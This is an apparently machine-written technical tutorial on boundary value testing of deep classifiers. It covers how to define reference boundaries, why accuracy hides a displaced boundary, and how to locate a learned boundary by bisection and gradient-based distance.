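# Boundary value testing of deep classifiers: finding inputs near the decision boundary and checking where the boundary lies

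## What boundary value testing means for a classifier

Boundary value testing checks software with inputs at the points where its output should change. Testers have used it on ordinary code for more than four decades, and researchers have since applied it to deep classifiers, which are neural networks that assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the surface between two regions is its decision boundary. Testers produce inputs close to this boundary and check whether it lies where it should according to a rule, a standard or human judgement.

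### Boundaries in ordinary software

Suppose a program should admit people aged 18 or over. The possible ages fall into two partitions, which are sets of inputs that the program should treat alike. A tester would try 17, 18 and 19, the ages at and next to the boundary between the partitions. If the programmer wrote "greater than 18" instead of "at least 18", the program would fail only at 18. A test with ten ages drawn at random between 0 and 99 would miss the mistake about nine times in ten.

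Myers described the method informally in 1979, and White and Cohen treated it more formally a year later, with test points on each border and slightly off it. The evidence that it beats random testing is favourable but mixed. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* describes an early study that found random inputs at least as effective, and later studies, including a trial on a real software project, that found boundary value testing more effective. Myers also conceded that he could offer no set procedure for finding the boundaries, and this is still the method's weak point. The age rule states its boundary explicitly, but most specifications are incomplete, vague or unwritten.

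Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish expected boundaries, which come from a specification or someone's analysis of it, from actual boundaries, which come from the code as it runs. They define boundary value testing as checking whether the two coincide, and boundary value exploration as the separate activity of looking for candidate boundaries. They caution that when expected and actual boundaries differ, the expectation may need correcting rather than the code.

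Exploration needs some way to recognise a boundary without being told where it is. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, borrowed one from calculus. A function's derivative is large where a small change of input produces a large change of output, so for a program P and two inputs a and b they compute

Q(a, b) = distance between the outputs P(a) and P(b) ÷ distance between the inputs a and b.

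Strictly, this is the program difference quotient, and the program derivative at a is the quotient when b is the other input nearest to a. In practice, people call both the "program derivative". For the age rule, the output distance is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree, and the input distance is the difference in years.

| Pair of ages | Correct program ("at least 18") | Faulty program ("greater than 18") |
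|---|---|---|
| 16 and 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 and 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 and 19 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The quotient is highest at the actual boundary in both programs. To see that the second program is faulty, a tester must also know that the rule puts the change between 17 and 18. The last row shows why the two inputs in a pair must be close together. The inputs 17 and 19 are on opposite sides of the boundary in both programs, so they cannot distinguish the two programs.

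Ages and yes-or-no answers have obvious distances. For other data, Feldt and Dobslaw propose the normalised compression distance, which treats two objects as similar if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. They tried it on two programs that add a pair of numbers under a specification that forbids sums of 6 or more. When they plotted the quotient over the input plane, it outlined a larger central region for the second program, which accepted sums that the specification forbids.

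*Automated black-box boundary value detection* introduces AutoBVA, a tool that uses the quotient to search for boundaries. One of its two strategies starts from a random input and takes increasingly large steps in one direction until the output changes noticeably, then narrows the search to the two neighbouring inputs between which the change happens. The other strategy tries only the immediate neighbours of each starting point. For speed, the tool measures output distance as the difference in length between the two printed outputs. The researchers ran it for 30 seconds at a time on 613 methods from 580 functions in the Julia programming language's base library. The stepping strategy found boundary candidates in 445 methods and the neighbour strategy in 440, just over 70% in each case.

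That measures how widely the search works, not how many faults it found. All the methods took at most three integers as input, and any two neighbouring inputs whose outputs differed in length counted as a candidate, so a function that only prints its argument yields a candidate between 9 and 10. The individual cases are more informative. Julia's *max*, which returns the larger of two numbers, threw an error when one number was −1 and the other was a very large unsigned integer. The researchers suspected a bug. Julia's core developers replied that the behaviour was not unexpected, and the exchange led to clearer documentation, a kind of correction Dobslaw and colleagues had allowed for. In a second case, *bytecount*, a much-copied function that turns a number of bytes into readable text, gives "999.9 kB" for 999,949 bytes and "1.0 MB" for 999,950. The researchers class its changes of unit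 as wrongly placed because of a known rounding error, though they doubt that a tester could spot the error from the pair alone. The tester would first have to decide whether the unit should change at exactly a million bytes or at the point where the value rounds to a million.

Later work on exploration has mostly widened the search. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) keeps the best pair found for each of many kinds of behaviour, whereas AutoBVA tends to return to the steepest changes. On a function that sorts people into weight categories by height and weight, AutoBVA found a handful of pairs on the line between "normal" and "overweight", while SETBVE traced the line across a wide range of heights, though its pairs had a somewhat lower average derivative. *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) has a language model devise the search steps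 for inputs such as strings and arrays, which have no obvious "small shift". Akbarova acknowledges that the field has no benchmark of programs with known boundaries, so researchers can tell which tool finds more but not what share of the boundaries either has found.

After a test finds a pair of inputs with a high derivative, people still have to work out what the boundary between them means and whether they want it there. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate explanations that a language model had written for 20 boundary pairs. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative. One explanation contained an invented claim, and its median rating for usefulness was 2 out of 5.

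### Scores, softmax and the learned boundary

A classifier is also a program, and the definitions above apply to it without much strain. Given an input x, the network computes one number for each class, the class score (the technical term is logit). A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z꜀ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z꜀)).

People usually read softmax outputs as probabilities, although the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with an output of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The prediction is the class with the highest output. Suppose a network for handwritten digits gives an image a score of 4 for "5", 3 for "6" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax turns these scores into about 0.66 for "5", 0.24 for "6" and 0.01 for each of the rest, so the prediction is "5".

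The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. Here the margin of "5" is 4 − 3 = 1. It is positive wherever the network predicts "5", negative wherever it predicts something else, and zero where "5" ties with another class for the highest score. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a tester who sees only probabilities can subtract those instead, which changes the size of the margin but not where it is zero.

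The learned boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. It is called learned because it comes from training, not from a programmer. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary the same way, but uses "margin" for the shortest distance in input space from an image to the boundary. Readers have to check whether "margin" means this distance or a difference between two scores, because the two can behave quite differently.

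In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) use a stricter condition, which requires the tied classes to share all the probability equally, so two classes would have 0.5 each. An image that gets 0.2 for "5", 0.2 for "6" and 0.075 for each other digit may well look like no digit at all. It lies on the boundary according to Mickisch and colleagues but fails the stricter condition.

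Exact ties are rare in computer arithmetic, so testers work with approximations. A boundary input is an input whose margin is close to zero. A boundary pair is two similar inputs that the classifier classifies differently. The learned boundary passes somewhere between them, as the boundary of the correct age program passes between 17 and 18.

### What does not carry over

For an age check, somebody specifies "18 or over" before anybody writes the program. A classifier of handwritten digits has no such specification, only tens of thousands of labeled images, and very few of them sit at the point where a 5 turns into a 6. It is also less clear what counts as a fault. In the age check, a fault could be a line of code with the wrong inequality sign. Weißl and colleagues point out that a trained network can misbehave even when the code that builds and trains it is free of bugs, because the training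 data were unbalanced or someone set a learning parameter badly.

The number of combinations is another difficulty. For a function that adds two integers, Weißl and colleagues count five values worth testing per argument (the smallest, the largest, the neighbour of each and one in the middle), which makes 5² = 25 combinations. A grey-scale digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 arguments, so the same method gives 5⁷⁸⁴ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 548 zeros. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 arguments. Almost none of these combinations would be worth running anyway, because an image in which every pixel is black, white or nearly so doesn't help a tester check how the classifier separates fives from sixes.

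Images also have no natural order in which one follows another, as 18 follows 17. The smallest possible step changes one pixel by one level of grey, which has no meaning to a person. Akbarova's problem with strings is worse for images, because the distance to the boundary depends heavily on the direction of travel. In earlier experiments, random noise seldom changed the prediction, while a carefully computed change of the same size often did. Mickisch and colleagues infer that the boundary is close to a typical image in a few directions and far away in most others. The program derivative is also harder to use with images. With integers, the distance between two different inputs cannot fall below 1, which caps the quotient for the age rule at 1. With images, and with a 0-or-1 distance between predicted classes, the quotient for two images in different classes keeps growing as they become more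 alike. A search that simply maximises it will therefore drift towards pairs that no person can tell apart, which are of little help in finding where one kind of digit ends and another begins.

Finally, most possible inputs belong to no class. Setting the 784 pixels at random, for example, produces grey static. Julia's date function raises an error when asked for 31 June, and AutoBVA uses such errors to sort its candidates into those that separate two valid outputs and those that separate a valid output from an error. An ordinary classifier raises no such error. Its softmax outputs sum to 1 for any input, and it picks the class with the highest score, so it labels even static as a digit.

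### Three borders

A tester of classifiers therefore has to distinguish three boundaries, whereas the age rule needed only two. The first is the learned boundary. The second is the reference boundary, where the class should change according to a rule, a standard, experts or human observers. It corresponds to Dobslaw and colleagues' expected boundary. The third is the edge of the validity domain, the set of inputs the classifier is meant to handle. Outside that domain, no answer counts as right or wrong.

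A handwritten 5 becomes a 6 if the open left end of its lower curve is extended upwards until it meets the upright stroke. Suppose that doing this in small steps produces 21 images, numbered 0 to 20, and that people read images 0 to 11 as a 5 and images 12 to 20 as a 6. The reference boundary on this path then lies between images 11 and 12. If the classifier under test (the trained network whose boundary is being checked) predicts "5" up to image 8 and "6" from image 9, its learned boundary lies three steps too early. The signed distance between the two boundaries along a stated path is called the displacement, which here is −3 if an early change counts as negative. The classifier gets images 9, 10 and 11 wrong, but an ordinary test set may contain no digits like them, which is one reason why high accuracy can hide a displaced boundary.

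In another series of images, the strokes of the same 5 are bent at random, a little more each time. People see a 5 up to image 13 and a scribble from image 14 on. The classifier predicts "5" up to image 16 and "3" from image 17 on.

Reporting images 16 and 17 as a failure would be a mistake, because the path left the validity domain between images 13 and 14, and beyond that point there is no reference boundary from which the learned one could be displaced. The two images still form a boundary pair, since they are close together, their predictions differ, and the margin passes through zero between them. If the prediction had changed at image 10, it would have been a real error, because people still saw a 5 there and the path had not yet reached a 3.

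Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. AutoBVA found that the weight-category function jumps from "underweight" to "severely obese" when a person 1 cm tall goes from 0 kg to 1 kg. The researchers' remedy is to limit the heights and weights that the function accepts. Marculescu and Feldt (2018), in *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space*, had already argued that the border between valid and invalid inputs is a good place to look for errors, because an input can be valid in the specification but invalid in the implementation. A height limit can be written in centimetres, but nobody has a comparable formula for "still recognisably a digit". The hardest images to judge are often those halfway between two classes. For these, a tester may need to ask people whether they see an ambiguous digit or no digit.

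### Boundary testing and robustness testing

Much research on decision boundaries concerns robustness. A robustness test slightly alters the pixels of an existing image with a known label and checks that the prediction stays the same. An image altered deliberately to change the prediction is called an adversarial example. The expected behaviour is simple to state, since a change too small to matter to a person should not matter to the classifier. In boundary testing, the change is large enough to matter. The tester wants the prediction to change somewhere between 5 and 6, and the dispute is about where.

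Weißl and colleagues distinguish robustness tests from functional tests by the kind of input they use. In their account, tools that alter or corrupt the pixels of existing images test robustness, because the altered image is functionally the same input. Functional tests use new inputs, such as a digit that nobody has written, to check whether the classifier generalises to them. DeepJanus, which searches by simulated evolution, and their own tool Mimicry, which mixes features of two classes inside an image generator, are both functional testing tools.

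The study by Mickisch and colleagues shows how far the answers to the two questions can diverge. They trained networks on three standard sets of small images (digits, items of clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles) and estimated, throughout training, the smallest pixel change that would move an image across the learned boundary. After an initial jump, the average distance to the boundary fell for both training and test images, and it kept falling while the error rate on test images improved. The boundary moved closer to the images in directions that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to mislead it, largely prevented the decline. The distances are estimates from an attack algorithm called DeepFool, which can overstate the true minimum, and the researchers offer no firm explanation for the trend.

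So a short distance of this kind is evidence of fragility, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how far the boundary between 5 and 6 is displaced. Conversely, a network could keep its prediction constant under every small alteration of every training image and still change from "5" to "6" three steps too early, because the images along that path are far from any training image in pixel terms and the robustness requirement does not apply to them.

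The name "boundary testing" can mislead here too, because Weißl and colleagues use it for finding inputs for which the classifier gives several classes nearly equal probabilities. In Dobslaw and colleagues' terms, this is exploration, since it locates the actual boundary but does not yet compare it with an expected one.

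## Deciding where the boundary should lie

A tester has to set the reference boundary before searching for the learned one. Suppose a search finds that the digit classifier switches from "5" to "6" at image 9, and only then does the tester decide which digit image 9 shows. The gap at the left of the curve is already narrower than in an ordinary 5, so the tester can easily see the beginnings of a 6 and accept the switch as correct.

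*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people doing much the same thing. Nine participants wrote criteria for a language model's answers and graded the answers against them. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria as they went, to fit the model's answers. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to accept an answer if most of its items were proper nouns.

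The same study also provides the best argument against fixing all the criteria in advance. Participants often couldn't say what they wanted until they had seen some bad answers, and the researchers doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people revised their criteria, but leaves open how much they were improving them and how much they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

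The solution is to learn from examples without seeing the classifier's answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to test items and label the results with no model involved, because seeing a model's outputs biases the edits towards that model's quirks. They allow a tester to try a model on a few early edits to learn which kinds are worth the effort, provided this stays separate from the labeling. For the digits, the tester would draft the reference using a few pilot paths, freeze it, and then start the search. If the reference later proves wrong, the tester can revise it, but must then judge all the results again, including those that looked fine.

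### What can serve as a reference

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides if an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles, and sorted them by what a tester would point to when defending a verdict. Just over half the oracles reached their verdicts without any specification. Their ranking of these sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument, as they acknowledge, and a defective specification can be worse than a well-checked program. But it is still useful to ask what a tester would point to when defending a proposed reference boundary.

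A computable rule is the easiest to defend. If the class follows from a quantity that anyone can calculate, as it does for the age check and for some classifiers of engineered materials, the tester can label any input, however close to the boundary, and measure the boundary's displacement exactly. The rule itself may still be wrong. For example, calculation cannot settle which of the two possible places for *bytecount*'s change of unit is right.

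An engineering standard also gives a number, but its writers chose that number for their own purpose. Often they wanted to limit the conditions a system has to handle, so the number marks the edge of the validity domain rather than a change of class. Riccio and Tonella (2020) used American highway guidelines this way in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. They counted a generated road as valid for a self-driving car at 15 mph only if its tightest curve had a radius of at least 47 feet.

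When experts supplied the labels, the tester has to find out what they were looking at. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the label was a clinician's reading of the same image the software received, or its origin could not be established. Comparing software with a clinician's reading measures agreement with the clinician. It measures detection of disease only as well as the clinician can see disease on that image, and on a single digital X-ray, readers found only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. One commercial product family detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was a consensus reading of the same images, and 47.9% when the reference was a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans.

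The missing lesions are mostly small. In a simulation, lesions inside the spongy part of the jawbone were not visible below 1 mm at the incisors or below 3 mm at the molars. Real lesions are less regular than simulated ones, so these exact thresholds may not hold in patients. If a tester measures along a scale of lesion size and uses X-ray readings as the authority, the reference boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" will lie at the size where lesions become visible, rather than where disease begins. A classifier that reproduced the experts' boundary exactly would have a displacement of zero but would miss the same small lesions they do.

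For a question such as whether a shape is a 5 or a 6, there may be no authority beyond the people who read digits. The tester then pools many observers' answers, often as a psychometric curve, which plots the share of people choosing each class along the scale. However, the observers' standards can change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. For the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, but their preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024.

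Whether an answer is good enough is a looser question than whether a shape is a 5, so I expect people's readings of digits to drift less. Chen and colleagues used verdicts on other unchanged models to correct for the drift, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A tester who needs observers more than once can likewise mix the same images into every session and check that the answers to them have not changed, which takes little extra work.

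Another classifier, or an earlier version of the same one, could replace all of these as the reference, but it may have the same error. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle taken from a program's current behavior will catch later changes but not existing bugs. If versions 1 and 2 both change from "5" to "6" three steps too early, comparing them will not reveal the error. A separately developed classifier is a better reference, but two networks trained on the same labeled images may well have learned the same displaced boundary.

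### Relations between inputs

Sometimes nobody can label either of two inputs, yet it is clear how the two answers ought to be related. Testers have used this idea under the name metamorphic testing since 1998. *Gimitest* (2026), which applies it to programs that learn by trial and error, gives the usual definition. For a program P and any two inputs x and y,

if r_in(x, y) holds, then r_out(P(x), P(y)) must hold.

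Here r_in is a relation between the inputs, such as "y is a slightly thicker drawing of x", and r_out is a relation between the outputs, such as "the class is the same". A pair that satisfies r_in and breaks r_out proves that the program is incorrect. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that the tester can establish this without knowing the correct output for either input. However, the tester doesn't learn which of the two outputs is wrong.

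"Same class" relations are not enough for boundary testing, because a classifier that outputs "5" for every input would satisfy all of them. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore pairs edits that should leave the answer unchanged with edits that should change it. The second kind exposes models that fail to account for a changed condition and repeat a memorised result.

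A tester can also require the classifier's outputs to follow an order. For example, if closing the gap in a 5 has already turned it into a 6, closing the gap further should not turn it back. *From Principles to Practice* describes such a test on a network that analyses satellite images of farmland. The network violated an ordering relation based on a vegetation index in 47.2% of 5,000 pairs, although it scored high on the standard accuracy measure.

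However, order alone does not determine where the boundary should lie. For the age check, a natural relation is that if the program admits a person, it must also admit anyone older. Both the correct program and the faulty one that admits people only from age 19 satisfy this relation.

A relation between inputs fixes the boundary's position if it swaps the two classes. Take a classifier that decides whether a road bends left or right, and let the scale be the curvature, negative for left and positive for right. Mirroring an image must reverse the answer. Suppose the learned boundary is at +0.2 instead of 0. A road with curvature +0.1 then gets the answer "left", and so does its mirror image at −0.1, so one of the answers must be wrong. If the prediction changes only once along the scale, only a boundary at 0 avoids such contradictions. The tester can therefore detect a displaced boundary without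 labels. However, the mirror image has to be a valid input, and it may not be, because mirroring a photograph also moves the traffic to the other side of the road.

In practice, most problems come from the input relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 tests that Terragni's group ran on three language models with 36 relations. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, but when the group checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In many of the others, a supposedly harmless edit had changed the meaning of the text, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. A tester who relies on relations should have people check a sample of the violations before counting them as errors.

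### When the reference should be a band

Placing the reference boundary for the digits between images 11 and 12 treats everyone's reading as changing at the same step. Observers, including specialists, disagree near the boundary. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite two specialists who independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth. Where the people who set the reference disagree, the tester has no grounds for calling either answer wrong, so the reference should be a band on the scale.

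The edges of a band are the last point at which the authority requires the first class and the first point at which it requires the second. Either answer is acceptable between them. Suppose that at least 90 of 100 observers read a 5 in each image up to image 9 and a 6 in each image from image 14 on, and that opinion is divided on the images in between. The learned boundary lay between images 8 and 9. The nearest acceptable position is between images 9 and 10, so the displacement is −1 instead of −3, and only image 9 counts as an error.

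A band is also useful when the quantity on the scale is hard to measure precisely, or when the authority allows two readings, as with *bytecount*. Riccio and Tonella found one valid road on which their better-trained car left its lane, and the road's tightest curve cleared the 47-foot limit by 0.371 feet. The road is valid under the standard, but a tester might reasonably want a few inches of tolerance on either side of the limit.

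Inputs inside the band are different from inputs outside the validity domain. Observers disagree on whether image 11 is a 5 or a 6, but they agree that it is a digit, so an answer of "3" would still be an error. The width of the band also has to be fixed before the search. Otherwise it can be widened until the results fit inside it, for example by replacing "all" with "most", as the two graders did with their proper nouns.

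### The statistically optimal boundary

In many tasks, the input doesn't determine the class. Two patients can have identical X-rays even though only one has the disease, so no single answer is right for both. The classifier can only choose the answer that does less harm on average, so where the boundary should lie depends on how common each class is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Call the classes A and B. Let π_A and π_B be their frequencies, and let f_A(x) and f_B(x) be their densities, which describe how often each class produces an input near x. Let c_AB be the cost of calling an A a "B", and c_BA the cost of calling a B an "A". Among inputs near x, answering "B" incurs an average cost proportional to π_A f_A(x) c_AB, because the answer is wrong whenever the input is an A. Answering "A" incurs a cost proportional to π_B f_B(x) c_BA. The best classifier picks the cheaper answer,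 and its boundary lies where the two costs are equal:

π_A c_AB f_A(x) = π_B c_BA f_B(x).

When classes are equally common and all errors are equally serious, the boundary is where the class densities are equal. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this definition.

For an example with numbers, let A have a normal distribution with mean 0, let B have one with mean 2, and let both have standard deviation 1. The ratio of the densities is

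f_B(x) ÷ f_A(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

Setting this equal to π_A c_AB ÷ (π_B c_BA) and taking logarithms gives the boundary

x* = 1 + ½ ln(π_A c_AB ÷ (π_B c_BA)).

| Frequency of A to B | Cost of missing a B, relative to the opposite mistake | Optimal boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | equal | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | equal | 1 + ln(9)/2 ≈ 2.10 |
| 1 to 1 | nine times as high | 1 − ln(9)/2 ≈ −0.10 |
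| 9 to 1 | nine times as high | 1 |

An input at x = 1.5 has a 73% probability of being a B if A and B are equally common. If A is nine times as common as B, that probability falls to 23%, and the best answer for the same input changes from "B" to "A".

A boundary can therefore look displaced even when the classifier has learned its training task perfectly. Suppose it trained on equal numbers of A and B and put the boundary at 1, but in use A is nine times as common as B. The boundary with the lowest error rate for that population is at 2.10, so the classifier's boundary is displaced by −1.10. The classifier will be wrong on 15.9% of inputs, whereas a boundary at 2.10 would be wrong on 7.0%. But the boundary at 2.10 would miss 54% of Bs, which hardly anyone would want if B is a disease. The reference boundary should therefore take into account how harmful each kind of error is, as well as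 how common each class is.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, varied the class frequencies in the test data for 30 medical image tasks, making one class up to ten times as common as another. Decision thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer optimal. When they readjusted the networks' scores using the expected class frequencies, the average penalty per decision fell by 25%. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned readjusting the scores. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early cancer in the gullet, still describes the problem as neglected in common practice.

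The readjustment needs no new training. In the example, if the softmax outputs match the true probabilities in the balanced training data, the margin of "B" is 2x − 2. Requiring this margin to exceed ln(9), about 2.20, instead of 0 moves the boundary from 1 to 2.10. Godau and colleagues similarly divide all the class scores by a common factor, then add a constant to each. Their method assumes that only the class frequencies change. If the disease also looks different in the new hospital, f_A and f_B have changed too, and using the old densities in the formula gives the wrong reference.

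When the frequencies of A and B are uncertain, the reference is again a band. If we know only that A is between five and nine times as common as B, the optimal boundary lies between 1.80 and 2.10.

None of this applies when a rule determines the class. A 17-year-old is under 18 however rare 17-year-olds are among the applicants. If a tester shifts such a boundary to suit the frequencies, the program will give more wrong answers.

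### Why accuracy hides a displaced boundary

Return to equal frequencies and equal costs, where the optimal boundary is 1. If the learned boundary is at b, the classifier is wrong about every A above b and every B below it, so its error rate is

E(b) = ½ [Φ(−b) + Φ(b − 2)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At b = 1, the error rate is 15.87%. At b = 1.2, it is 16.35%. The displacement is a fifth of a standard deviation and accuracy has fallen by less than half a percentage point.

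This is because new correct answers offset most of the new mistakes. About 4.8% of all inputs lie between 1 and 1.2, and the classifier now calls them "A" instead of "B". Bs that it used to get right make up 2.7% of all inputs, and As that it used to get wrong make up 2.2%. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.48 percentage points, calculated from the unrounded figures.

More generally, the extra error is the integral of ½|f_A(x) − f_B(x)| over the region between the two boundaries. (Hu and colleagues omit the ½, which does not affect the convergence rates they study.) The integrand is zero at the optimum, where the two densities are equal, and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it. The integral is therefore roughly the area of a triangle whose base and height both grow with the displacement δ. In this example, the extra error is about 0.121 δ², so it is second order in δ, and halving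 the displacement roughly quarters it.

How many random tests would reveal it? Suppose the tester knows that the best possible error rate is p = 15.87% and wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase of d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d².

| Displacement | Error rate | Increase, in percentage points | Random labeled inputs needed |
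|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.99% | 0.12 | about 720,000 |
| 0.2 | 16.35% | 0.48 | about 45,000 |
| 0.4 | 17.75% | 1.88 | about 2,900 |

Halving the displacement multiplies the number of tests by sixteen, because the loss shrinks with the square of the displacement and the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the loss. The calculation also makes the task easier than it would normally be, by assuming that the tester knows the best possible error rate. A tester who can choose x freely could instead locate the learned boundary to within 0.01 in eight steps, by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 2.

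A loss in total accuracy that is too small to detect can still matter if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, because the loss isn't spread evenly between the classes. Moving the boundary to 1.2 raises the error rate among Bs from 15.9% to 21.2%, so the classifier misses a third more of them, while the error rate among As falls to 11.5%. By the same formula, a tester could detect the change in the Bs' error rate with fewer than 400 Bs. Separate error rates are therefore worth reporting, but they won't always reveal a misplaced boundary. A real boundary may lie too early along some paths and too late along others, and then the errors can cancel within a class as well.

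The second-order loss also depends on the classes overlapping smoothly. Hu and colleagues describe the overlap by an exponent κ, which is larger the more sharply the two densities separate near the boundary. Their condition implies that a displacement δ typically adds a loss proportional to δ^(1 + 1/κ). In the example κ is 1, which gives δ². If the classes don't overlap at all, κ is infinite and the added loss is proportional to δ, because every input between the two boundaries is misclassified and nothing offsets these errors.

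Digits that people read without hesitation are close to this second case. Testers miss the displaced boundary there because, as with images 9 to 11, an ordinary test set has hardly any digits between the learned boundary and the reference boundary. If one random digit in 10,000 fell between the two, a tester would need about 30,000 random digits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Writing the reference down

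A written reference needs six entries. Medical reporting guidelines already include some of them. For example, under *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should state and justify any cut-off on a continuous scale and explicitly describe the reference standard. The right-hand column fills in the template for the path from 5 to 6 with invented details.

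| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | The classes on either side, and whether "neither" is a permitted answer | "5" and "6"; observers may answer "no digit" |
| Scale | The path or measured quantity, its units and its direction | Closing the gap in 20 equal steps, images 0 to 20; an early change is negative |
| Band | The last point that requires one class, the first that requires the other, and how the tester chose them | "5" up to image 9, "6" from image 14; at least 90% agreement |
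| Authority | The rule, standard, experts or observers, with the date and what they saw | 100 adults in March 2026, images in random order, no predictions shown |
| Population | The inputs the classifier must handle, and the frequency of each class in use | Handwritten forms; 5 and 6 equally common |
| Costs | The relative cost of each mistake | Equal |

When the authority is a computable rule, the last two entries don't affect where the boundary should lie, but they still help the tester judge how much an error matters. When the classes overlap, the tester needs both entries to calculate the optimal boundary.

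## Locating the boundary from a single input

After fixing the reference boundary, the tester searches for the learned one. The simplest method needs only the classifier's predicted labels. Faster methods also use the gradients of its class scores. Proving that no boundary lies within a given distance of the input requires the network's weights.

### Bisecting a path

Bisection starts from two inputs with different predictions and a path between them. The path can be a straight blend, in which each pixel changes linearly from its value in one image to its value in the other, or a drawn path, such as one that gradually closes the gap in a 5. The tester gets the prediction at the midpoint of the path, keeps the half whose ends still have different predictions, and repeats.

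On the path from 5 to 6, image 0 is at t = 0 and image 20 at t = 1. Suppose the prediction changes at t = 0.42, between image 8 (t = 0.40) and image 9 (t = 0.45).

| Halving | t tested | Prediction | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "6" | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | "5" | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | "5" | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | "6" | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 0.42017 | "6" | 0.41992 to 0.42017 |

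Twelve halvings locate the crossing to within 1/4096 of the path, using 14 predictions including the two at the ends. On a straight blend, that is often more precision than an image file can store. Most files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, and after eight halvings the two remaining images differ by less than one level in every pixel. Further halvings help only if the classifier accepts fractional pixel values.

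A network's class scores normally change continuously with the input, so the margin of "5", which is positive at one end and negative at the other, must cross zero at least once between them, and may cross it several times. Suppose the prediction is "5" up to t = 0.30, "6" from there to 0.40, "5" again up to 0.70, and "6" for the rest. The midpoint is classified as "5", so the tester discards the left half, which contains two of the three crossings, and reports a single boundary at 0.70. This misses a fault in the discarded half, where the prediction returns from "6" to "5" as the gap closes.

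The tester can find such stretches by getting predictions for all 21 images and then bisecting every step where the label changes. Halving a step eight times locates a crossing to within 1/5120 of the path. The tester can still miss two crossings between neighbouring images, and a finer grid makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The midpoint may also get a third label, such as "3". The tester can continue by treating every label as either "5" or "not 5", but the final pair may then lie on the boundary between 5 and 3. Checking both labels in that pair avoids mistakenly recording it as the place where a 5 becomes a 6.

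### The first-order distance

With only one input and no path, the tester needs to know in which direction the boundary lies. The gradient of the margin provides an estimate. Let m(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. Its gradient, ∇m(x), lists how fast the margin rises as each pixel value rises. For a small change δ to the image,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ.

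At the boundary the margin is zero, so the change must satisfy ∇m(x) · δ = −m(x). A change of length ‖δ‖ lowers the right-hand side by at most ‖∇m(x)‖ × ‖δ‖, and it achieves this only if it points directly against the gradient. The shortest change that brings the approximation to zero therefore has length

d₁(x) = m(x) ÷ ‖∇m(x)‖.

The first-order distance from an input to the boundary is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. If the margin is 0.8 and the gradient has norm 4, the distance is 0.2. For an image of two pixels with gradient (2.4, 3.2), the corresponding change is (−0.12, −0.16), which lowers the margin by 0.288 + 0.512 = 0.8.

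For a linear classifier, the margin w · x + b has gradient w everywhere, so the first-order distance to the boundary is exact.

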